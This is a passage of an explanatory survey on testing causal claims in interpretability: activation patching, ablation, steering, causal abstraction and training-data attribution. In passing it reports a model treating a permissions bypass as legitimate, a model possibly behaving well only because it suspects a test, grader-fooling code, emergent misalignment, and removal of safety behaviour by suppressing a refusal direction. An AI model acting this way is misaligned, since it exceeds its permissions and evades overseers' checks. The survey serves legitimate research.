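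The descriptions of Gemma's activations sometimes improved Opus's predictions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. Opus estimated how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned that MiniLM can't write text, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate.

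In another case the descriptions were misleading. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name belongs to a famous streamer, and the descriptions of the activations were about famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known example. But "xqc" appeared elsewhere in the prompt as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and when the agent changed that setting, Gemma stopped looking up "xqc". The descriptions may have correctly captured what Gemma associated with the name, but they did not show where the name had come from.

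The tools' outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the relationship between them. For 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other, and found that it did in only 3 cases (0.6%). The figure was still only 1.2% when they searched the descriptions produced for every word of the transcript, so the predictor had not just looked in the wrong places.

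Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones. Adding them to a prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by just 0.001. The predictor therefore had to infer a cause from two things appearing near each other, which it could already do from the transcript.

### Why the same tools find hidden quirks

The researchers chose these three tools because the tools had worked in earlier tests called auditing games. In an auditing game, one team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a narrow set of examples) to have a quirk and hide it. An investigator then tries to discover the quirk, and activation-reading tools have clearly helped.

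Researchers have trained models to keep a word secret. An investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the model starts its reply and pick out any that haven't come up in the conversation. The secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt explains why it is active.

Ordinary behaviour usually offers no such clue. The prompt contained "max", "min" and "xqc", along with many other things. An investigator had to work out which of them mattered, and a list of active concepts doesn't show which ones did. A deployer who hears that a tool uncovered hidden objectives in a test should therefore ask whether somebody had planted them by fine-tuning.

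### What the result means for system cards

System cards are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests, and Anthropic's often include evidence from tools that read the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, discuss what their result implies for these reports. One of their examples from a recent card is "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

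The sentence describes a belief and makes no explicit causal claim, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought this was wrong. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs are only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what an investigator could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

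The study also gives reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviours it covered were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to recognise in activations. The test is only a stand-in for real use, since anyone who can run the model can run the edit instead of predicting its result. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

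In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study, one of the researchers says that the test was fair and the result counts against the tools, but that it didn't test the strongest case for them. That case is a question that behaviour can't answer, such as whether a model refrained from seriously harming someone only because it suspected a test. Answering this with prompt edits would require a scenario that looks real and offers a chance to do great harm, which is very hard to build. But the same difficulty makes it hard to check whether a tool's answer is right, so success on easier questions is the main evidence anyone could have for trusting the tool.

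Another common defence is that these tools can suggest hypotheses even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, the model answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training examples. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a company that wants hypotheses can try asking a capable model first. The tools may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual.

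### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They used roughly 37,000 claims to train Qwen3-8B and roughly 40,000 to train the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

After training, both models were much better at judging new claims, including claims from a different source of prompts. They were about as good as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not covered. In one test, users asked for a moral judgement and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict, whether or not this was true. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had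 not. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still rarely said yes, identifying only 11% of those where the opinion had mattered.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

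A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider lacks, or it may just have learned from examples how it tends to behave. To find out which, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Llama learned to predict Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa, so they found no sign of privileged access.

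Li and colleagues, using the same two models and planted hints, did find that models explained themselves better than other models could. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear on more varied behaviour only with more training data. For now, a deployer who wants to know how an edit would affect a model has no clear reason to ask that model instead of another capable one. Running the edit usually takes little enough effort that the deployer doesn't need to ask either.

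## What does changing a model's internals prove?

Editing a prompt can show which words cause a behaviour, but not which parts of the model turn those words into the behaviour. To find that out, researchers change the model's activations while it is running. This is an intervention, so it can support causal claims that a probe can't, but researchers often claim more than it supports.

### Ablation, patching and steering

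Ablation means removing or neutralising one component of a model, such as a layer or a smaller unit within a layer. The researcher runs the model on a prompt but replaces the component's output with other values, such as zeros or the component's average output over many prompts. The later layers run as usual, and the researcher compares the result with a normal run. The difference estimates how much the answer to that prompt depends on the component.

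Ablation can show that a model needs a component to give an answer, but it doesn't by itself show what the component does. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry several pieces of information, such as that the text is English, that it is about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a component that handles any of these could stop the model from answering "Rome".

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations in one run with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure along these lines:

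1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for other components.

This procedure finds the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", it would find the components that handle the language.

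Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. A researcher can find a direction for refusal by averaging the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. She then adds this direction to the activations on new prompts at various strengths to estimate P(refusal | do(h := h + αv)), where h is the normal activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. If refusals rise with α, she has found a way to control refusals.

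### Nearly sufficient and hardly necessary

In an example with invented numbers, a model's score for "Rome" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and 0 on the Louvre prompt. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. A researcher copies component A's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the score rises to 3. She then ablates A in the clean run by replacing its activations with those from the corrupted run, and the score falls only to 3.5.

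share restored = (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 75%

share lost = (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 0) = 12.5%

Component A is nearly sufficient for the answer but hardly necessary, because component B takes over when A fails. A developer could therefore get most of the way to making the model say "Rome" by changing A, but deleting A would do very little to make the model forget where the Colosseum is.

A is a mediator, a variable that transmits part of the effect of one thing on another. Changing the landmark changes the score by 4 points in total. A alone can transmit 3 of those points, and everything except A can transmit 3.5. These figures add up to more than 4 because much of the effect can pass through either A or B, so A's contribution has no single value.

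Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the opposite case, in which the answer depends on both of two components. Patching either one alone into the corrupted run restores nothing, while corrupting either one alone in the clean run makes the answer wrong. A researcher who tests in only one direction can therefore miss important components.

Some components pass the sufficiency test too easily. In the clean run, a late component receives the results of all the earlier layers, so copying its activations can restore the answer even if the component only passes on what other components computed.

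### Testing a hypothesis about the whole computation

Patching one component at a time produces a list of parts. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, tests a hypothesis about how the parts work together. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the computation, guesses which activations correspond to each step, and swaps the matching parts between two runs.

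The network that adds three numbers, described earlier, is an example. Replacing the subtotal in the run on 1, 3 and 5 with the one from the run on 4, 5 and 6 should give 9 + 5 = 14 if the network adds the first two numbers first, but 1 + 11 = 12 if it adds the last two first.

A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which its output matches the prediction. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can answer every ordinary test question correctly and still fall short on this measure. Such a network solves the test without consistently following the simple model's steps, which could cause trouble on unfamiliar inputs.

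The hard part is finding the matching activations, because there are so many candidates. Distributed alignment search, a later method, finds them by adjusting a set of directions in the activations during training until swaps along them have the predicted effect. This makes the search practical, but the method can also select a direction just because it gives the expected result.

### Components that take over

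Component B has real counterparts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the answer's score, and how much the score fell when they ablated that layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. When they ablated one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later one often increased its own contribution.

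Later work suggests that this compensation makes ablation less sensitive but not useless. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across several models, but it was imperfect, and ablations still had a small, noticeable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A researcher who suspects a backup can ablate both components together.

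Even without backups, an ablation can have little effect if it misses much of the relevant information. The 15 name patterns that Munigety removed from GPT-2 small, with little effect on its answers, accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so much of the information may have been elsewhere.

### States the model never enters

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Setting a component's output to zero, called zero ablation, can do this because zero is not a neutral value for most components. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of experiment, warns that the problem is inherent to zero ablation.

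Copying values from one real run into another can also put a model in a state it never reaches normally, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first number from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Each number is normal, but the combination never occurs. Critics of SHAP make the same complaint about its use of unrealistic inputs, such as an adult who weighs 50 kg and has a body mass index of 40.

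Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, moved activations away from their natural range. They stress that this doesn't by itself make the results wrong, since the shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. But the shift can also activate a normally inactive part of the network, which then produces the answer the researcher expected.

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least, so that less of the drop in performance comes from the replacement being unusual. Grant and colleagues changed the training of distributed alignment search to penalise unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate.

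A control can also help rule out general disruption as the cause of a result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations at one position in the text and restored 24.3% of the confidence that Gemma 3 had expressed. Patching at the next position moved the activations about as far from normal but restored nothing (−1.4%). General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the first result, although a small push in an unusual direction could still have mattered.

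### An effect through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching can mislead when it changes only one direction within a component. Suppose a component has two activations, and later layers respond only to the second. The Colosseum prompt gives a = (2, 0) and the Louvre prompt gives b = (0, 0). Only the first activation differs, so copying the whole component from one run to the other has no effect on the output.

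Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. She leaves the rest of the Louvre activations alone and replaces the part that lies along v:

patched activations = b + (a·v − b·v)v = (0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both normal runs. Later layers respond to it, and the model may answer "Rome". The patch worked through a dormant pathway that neither prompt uses, so this result doesn't show that the diagonal direction represents the landmark, though a researcher would naturally conclude that it does.

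Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task where a model has to work out whether John gave the drink to Mary. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode a name's position, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. It also found a genuine direction for the same information when they applied it at a place that earlier analysis had shown to be important. Successfully changing the output therefore doesn't show whether the direction the method found is genuine.

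Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some sensible explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute matters a lot to someone investigating an incident, who needs to know what the model normally does, but little to a deployer who only wants a control that works. The numerical example suggests one simple check. If patching part of a component has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the result for the part is suspect.

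### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

A company whose model has learned a false claim might try to find where the model stores it and change it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this plan on 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers first traced each fact by adding random noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Next, they used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer, to replace each fact with a false one.

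Edits did not generally work better at the layers where restoring the activations helped most, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between the effect of restoring activations and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

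The edits nearly always worked, so there was little variation in their success for tracing to predict. On average, they achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last. This also means that an edit's success in one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Makelov and colleagues suggest that edits can succeed this widely because a ROME-style edit can open a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer contains the fact.

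Hase and colleagues did find a relationship when they designed the edit to closely resemble the tracing experiment. Even then, someone choosing a layer to edit would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

An edit that works on one question may also fail on others. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which edits stopped working when the question was reworded, and Makelov and colleagues cite work in which related facts did not change as they should. The company can test for both problems by rewording the question and by asking other questions whose answers depend on the edited fact.

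By 2026, advice to researchers reflected many of these failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence for a circuit, which is a set of connected components that produces a behaviour. Patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. Component A would fail the ablation test.

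### Several explanations can pass every test

Even a full set of successful tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to try a huge number of candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or testing separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

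The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations that were consistent with its activations. The researchers also used swaps to test two step-by-step algorithms. Both got perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

The number of circuits is less impressive than it sounds, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit creates another working circuit. The result for the algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they are incompatible accounts of how the network reaches its answer, yet each correctly predicted the result of every swap.

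Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that had learned several tasks at once had fewer. Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could be smaller in such models. However, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

A further problem with causal abstraction is that it requires a map that translates activations into the steps of the simple model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task will fit any network that performs it. They also fitted complicated maps to language models with random weights, and these maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a version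 of the Mary and John task. The models had learned nothing, so the accuracy came from fitting the map, much as a flexible probe can memorise which words are nouns.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested on this task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But the restriction makes sense only if models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though small research networks do have such variables. Most researchers search with linear methods, so the lack of nonlinear examples is weaker evidence than it seems.

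Some philosophers think the search for a single correct explanation is a mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare neural networks to living things, which biologists can study as organs, cells or molecules. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is a good reason not to worry when explanations differ only in their level of detail. It doesn't help as much with the two XOR algorithms, because they are rival explanations at the same level. They predict the same results for every test so far, but they could predict different results for a change nobody has tried, and a deployer might be the first to try it.

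### How strongly researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues' survey of 186 claims drew on 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and rated each twice on Pearl's three levels, once for what the method could establish and once for the claim as worded. Patching and ablation counted as interventional methods. Claims worded with "mediates" also counted as interventional, while those worded with "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" counted as counterfactual, the highest level. A claim had a gap if its wording was rated higher than its method.

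By this measure, 53.5% of the claims had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

The percentage depends a lot on how you read a few words. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rated all the claims again. Their agreement about the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. All seven chose the same level for only 34% of the claims. In this round, which used a fixed prompt, Opus 4.5 found gaps in just 42%. In the paper's checklist for researchers, "X encodes Y" is listed as a claim about association, but in the survey "encodes" was placed at the highest level.

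The survey shows that common phrases in these papers can easily be read as claiming more than the experiments justify. It doesn't establish that half of all claims in the field are exaggerated, and it warns against being cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

The paper's case studies illustrate this point better than its percentage does. In one, patching a set of components changes a behaviour, and the researchers call the set "the mechanism". They have shown that changing the set is enough to shift the output, but not that the behaviour depends on it or that no other set would have the same effect. In another, adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, and the researchers conclude that the model has a refusal variable. They can control refusals with the direction, but it may combine refusal with other concepts or work through a route that the model doesn't normally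 use. The evidence would be stronger if the direction worked on different kinds of prompt, affected little else and combined predictably with other changes.

### What "we found the refusal feature" means for a deployer

A supplier that makes this claim may have done any of several experiments.

| What the supplier did | What a deployer can expect on similar prompts | What the deployer can't assume |
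|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusals from the feature | A monitor that detects likely refusals | That changing the feature will change refusals |
| Added the feature and saw more refusals | A way to make the model refuse more | That ordinary refusals depend on the feature |
| Removed the feature and saw fewer refusals | A way to make the model refuse less | That nothing else causes refusals |

Suppose that adding an internal feature raises a model's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 95%, while removing it lowers refusals of dangerous requests only from 90% to 80%. The feature is nearly sufficient for refusal but usually not necessary. A company could use it to make the model refuse almost everything in an emergency. But turning the feature down probably wouldn't fix an assistant that refuses too much, because most of the refusals tested still happened without it.

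Some refusal features are much closer to necessary. Munigety cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which suppressing a single direction removed safety behaviour from chat models. Anyone who can download such a model can do the same, so the feature is a security weakness as well as a means of control.

A feature may also behave differently on the company's own prompts. Munigety tested GPT-2 small with reworded sentences, unfamiliar names and new subject matter. The most important component patching had identified worked almost as well on the reworded sentences as on the originals. The patterns for individual names were less reliable. They could still respond to their names as before, but removing them had much less effect on the answer. If larger models behave the same way, a feature could remain useful for monitoring a model after it has stopped being useful for controlling it.

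A company that can't run these experiments can send the supplier a few hundred of its own prompts. It should ask for the refusal rate with the feature unchanged, added and removed, and with a random direction of the same size added as a control. It should also ask how each change affects the quality of the model's answers when it doesn't refuse.

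## Can a behaviour be traced to the training data that caused it?

A developer could find the feature inside the support assistant that makes it refuse requests containing "kill", and still not know why the assistant learned to refuse them. Suppose the developer suspects that the cause was a batch of training examples in which an assistant refused such requests. The causal question is whether the assistant would still refuse them if those examples had been left out of training.

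Retraining a model without particular training examples would show whether they caused a behaviour. This is too expensive to do for every suspicion, so people often look for training examples that resemble the output instead. If a model refuses requests containing the word "kill", for instance, a search for that word might turn up an example in which an assistant explains how to kill a frozen program. This example closely resembles the refused requests, but training on it would have made refusals less likely.

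Testing one example at a time can also mislead. If 100 examples each taught the assistant to refuse, leaving out any one of them might change nothing, while leaving out all 100 might end the refusals.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what would change if a developer left one example out of the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

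Training adjusts a model's weights, written θ. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it, and training tries to make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible. Removing an example z shifts the weights by roughly

change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The weights tend to move in that direction when z is removed from training. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss curves, and therefore how much the other examples limit the move.

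For example, a model with one weight learns the average of ten numbers, nine 4s and a 14. The weight is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the weight by −0.9, to 4.1, but retraining without the 14 gives a weight of 4.

The effect on a particular output also depends on that output's own gradient:

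change in loss on the output ≈ (1/n) ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, the model would be less likely to give the output without z, so z contributed to it. If it is negative, z made the output less likely. In one of Koh and Liang's examples, a correctly labelled picture of a 7 made a model less confident that another 7 was a 7. Measuring the similarity of the two pictures did not reveal this effect.

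Koh and Liang checked the formula by removing pictures one at a time and retraining. For a simple model, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

### Why the estimate differs from retraining

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is normally true of a large neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC.

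In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found three main reasons why influence function estimates differ from the results of retraining. The formula starts from the finished model, but retraining from scratch can end at a different solution. The usual calculation also includes a term that keeps the weights close to their current values. Finally, developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so if they train further without an example, some of the change in the model comes from the extra training.

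Bae and colleagues showed that influence functions are much better at estimating how the finished model would change if someone removed the effect of one example, while keeping the model's other predictions as similar as possible, than at estimating the result of retraining without that example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets them in the same way. Such an estimate is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour would never have arisen without the example.

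### Removing influential examples

Researchers can test a ranking of training examples by removing the top group, retraining the model, and comparing the result with what happens when a random group is removed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then retrained it 12 times for each method of choosing which 20% to remove.

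| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

The influence ranking showed differences between examples that the harmfulness ratings mostly missed. But removing the most influential fifth left most of the misalignment, because the remaining examples had much the same effect. Even a random 5% of the data was enough to produce the full misalignment.

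Influence scores calculated from a different model generally worked less well, so a deployer can't assume that the most harmful examples for one model are also the most harmful for another. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some examples more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

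### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a harmful behaviour that arose unintentionally in OLMo 2 7B during preference training. In this kind of training, a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked accepted and the other rejected.

Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but when the request included a limit of 50 words, it complied 95% of the time. The researchers looked for the training pairs responsible in four steps:

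1. Find 150 harmful requests with which only the later version complied, and only when they included an instruction about style or format.
2. Run both versions' responses through the earlier model, and subtract its activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response. The average difference gives a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
3. Calculate a similar direction for each of the 378,000 training pairs by subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
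4. Rank the pairs by how closely their direction matches the behaviour's.

This ranking measures resemblance, so it could not show by itself that the top pairs caused the behaviour. The causal evidence came from changing the data and repeating the preference training.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
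| Remove every pair with a response from any of four AI models, out of the 20 that wrote the data | 84% |

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o, another AI model, had graded the responses to decide which to accept, and it may have scored responses too highly for following detailed instructions.

Only the 63% figure measures what would have happened without the top 30,000 pairs. Swapping their labels also gives the model thousands of new examples of refusing, which could reduce harmful responses whatever had caused them. Removing four models' responses also removes harmless pairs. Each ranking method picked a different set of four models, so the 84% figure doesn't show that only those models' responses caused the harmful behaviour.

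Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with an AI judge of toxicity and with a method based on gradients. Removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour less with either of these rankings than with the activation method, but removing the smallest number tested reduced it more. The activation method cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests, which involved generating and scoring about 3.2 million responses.

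The problem extends beyond OLMo 2. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on two open datasets improved models' general performance but made them less robust to certain harmful requests.

### Behaviours with no identifiable source

Other behaviours are much harder to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that an OLMo model had picked up when it learned to act as an assistant. For most of these habits, removing the training examples chosen by AI judges, probes or influence functions worked no better than removing random ones.

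One of the model's habits was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the documents did not make the model say this less often. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the general habits.

The researchers' best guess is that this training brought out an assistant-like manner the model had already learned. If so, almost any of the examples would have been enough, and no small group of them was the cause. Refusal was the main exception, which fits Goodfire's success in reducing harmful compliance.

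### Using the order of training as an experiment

Developers usually shuffle the training data, which makes some causal estimates possible without retraining. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this shuffling to measure memorisation, defined as how much training on a text affects the model's ability to predict it. A model might complete a simple or familiar text word for word without having trained on it, so the common shortcut of checking for exact completion can wrongly indicate memorisation.

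Their method, difference-in-differences, compares texts the model trained on during some period with texts it never trained on:

effect = (after − before, trained texts) − (after − before, untrained texts)

Suppose the model's average score for predicting the trained texts rises from 50 to 58, while its score for the untrained texts rises from 51 to 56. The model became 5 points better at predicting text in general, so training on those particular texts added 3 of the 8 points. This assumes that the score for the trained texts would also have risen by 5 points if the model had not trained on them, which is plausible if chance decided which texts the model saw and when.

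Lesci and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Larger models memorised more and retained what they memorised for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorised the most recent texts best and had forgotten many earlier ones. A developer who needs to train on sensitive text but doesn't want the model to memorise it could therefore put that text early in training.

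The method gives averages for groups of texts, not results for individual texts. It also can't easily show what taught a model to refuse, because examples that change how the model refuses can affect its response to any request, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers build benchmarks by planting examples in the training data, so that they know what a method should find. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then made the task harder by adding examples in which an assistant refused an unsafe request. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores fell from 0.99 to 0.59 for a method that compares activations and from 0.63 to 0.37 for a gradient-based method, where 1 is perfect. Both methods often mistook the refusals for unsafe examples. The score of a safety classifier that simply read the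 text fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a model invented facts, so that only certain documents could have been the source. When one document taught each fact, TRAK, a well-known gradient-based method, found about 90% of those documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test question reduced this to almost zero.

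Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how these methods score words. The usual gradient for a word is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the word that states the fact has only 1% of its original weight, and averaging over the whole document reduces its influence further. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points depending on the method.

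They also tested the first of these changes by retraining on a separate benchmark. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest had lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8%. Removing the documents that the corrected scores ranked highest lowered it by 40%.

Ordinary word matching did well on the invented facts because each had distinctive names. But a document that states a fact did not necessarily cause the model to produce it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that word matching was better at finding documents that stated a fact, but that documents without the fact could still influence the model's answer.

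### Comparing the old version with the new

When a behaviour appears after an update, the new version can be compared with the earlier one. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* that explanations should address the difference between the versions. In their example, a medical assistant recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before a change and 20% afterwards. An importance score might show that the new version relies heavily on the word "mild", but that would not explain the drop if the old version relied on the word just as much.

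Another recommended check is a placebo control, which compares the training update with one that should not have caused the change in behaviour. If fine-tuning on harmless text alters the same layers just as much, the alteration probably doesn't explain the new behaviour.

To illustrate the approach, they fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical advice and compared it with the original on 15 prompts. The two models' activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations in that layer with the original's made its answers more like the original's. This is only modest evidence about where the change occurred, because the layer is so late in the model. The test also measured how similar the answers were, not how safe they were.

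Testing each new version may be enough for a company that only has to decide whether to install an update, since it can reject a version that fails. But a developer who wants to fix the behaviour needs to know what changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues want companies to publish transition reports with major updates, listing changes in behaviour, the evidence for their causes and what remains uncertain.

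### What a deployer can test

A deployer who fine-tunes a model has the data for that stage and can run the causal test directly. Suppose the travel company fine-tuned its assistant on 3,000 old conversations, and suspects 200 in which staff offered refunds as a gesture of goodwill. It can compare four models:

| Model | Refund promises (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% |
| Fine-tuned on all 3,000 conversations | 30% |
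| Fine-tuned without 200 random conversations | 29% |
| Fine-tuned without the 200 goodwill conversations | 12% |

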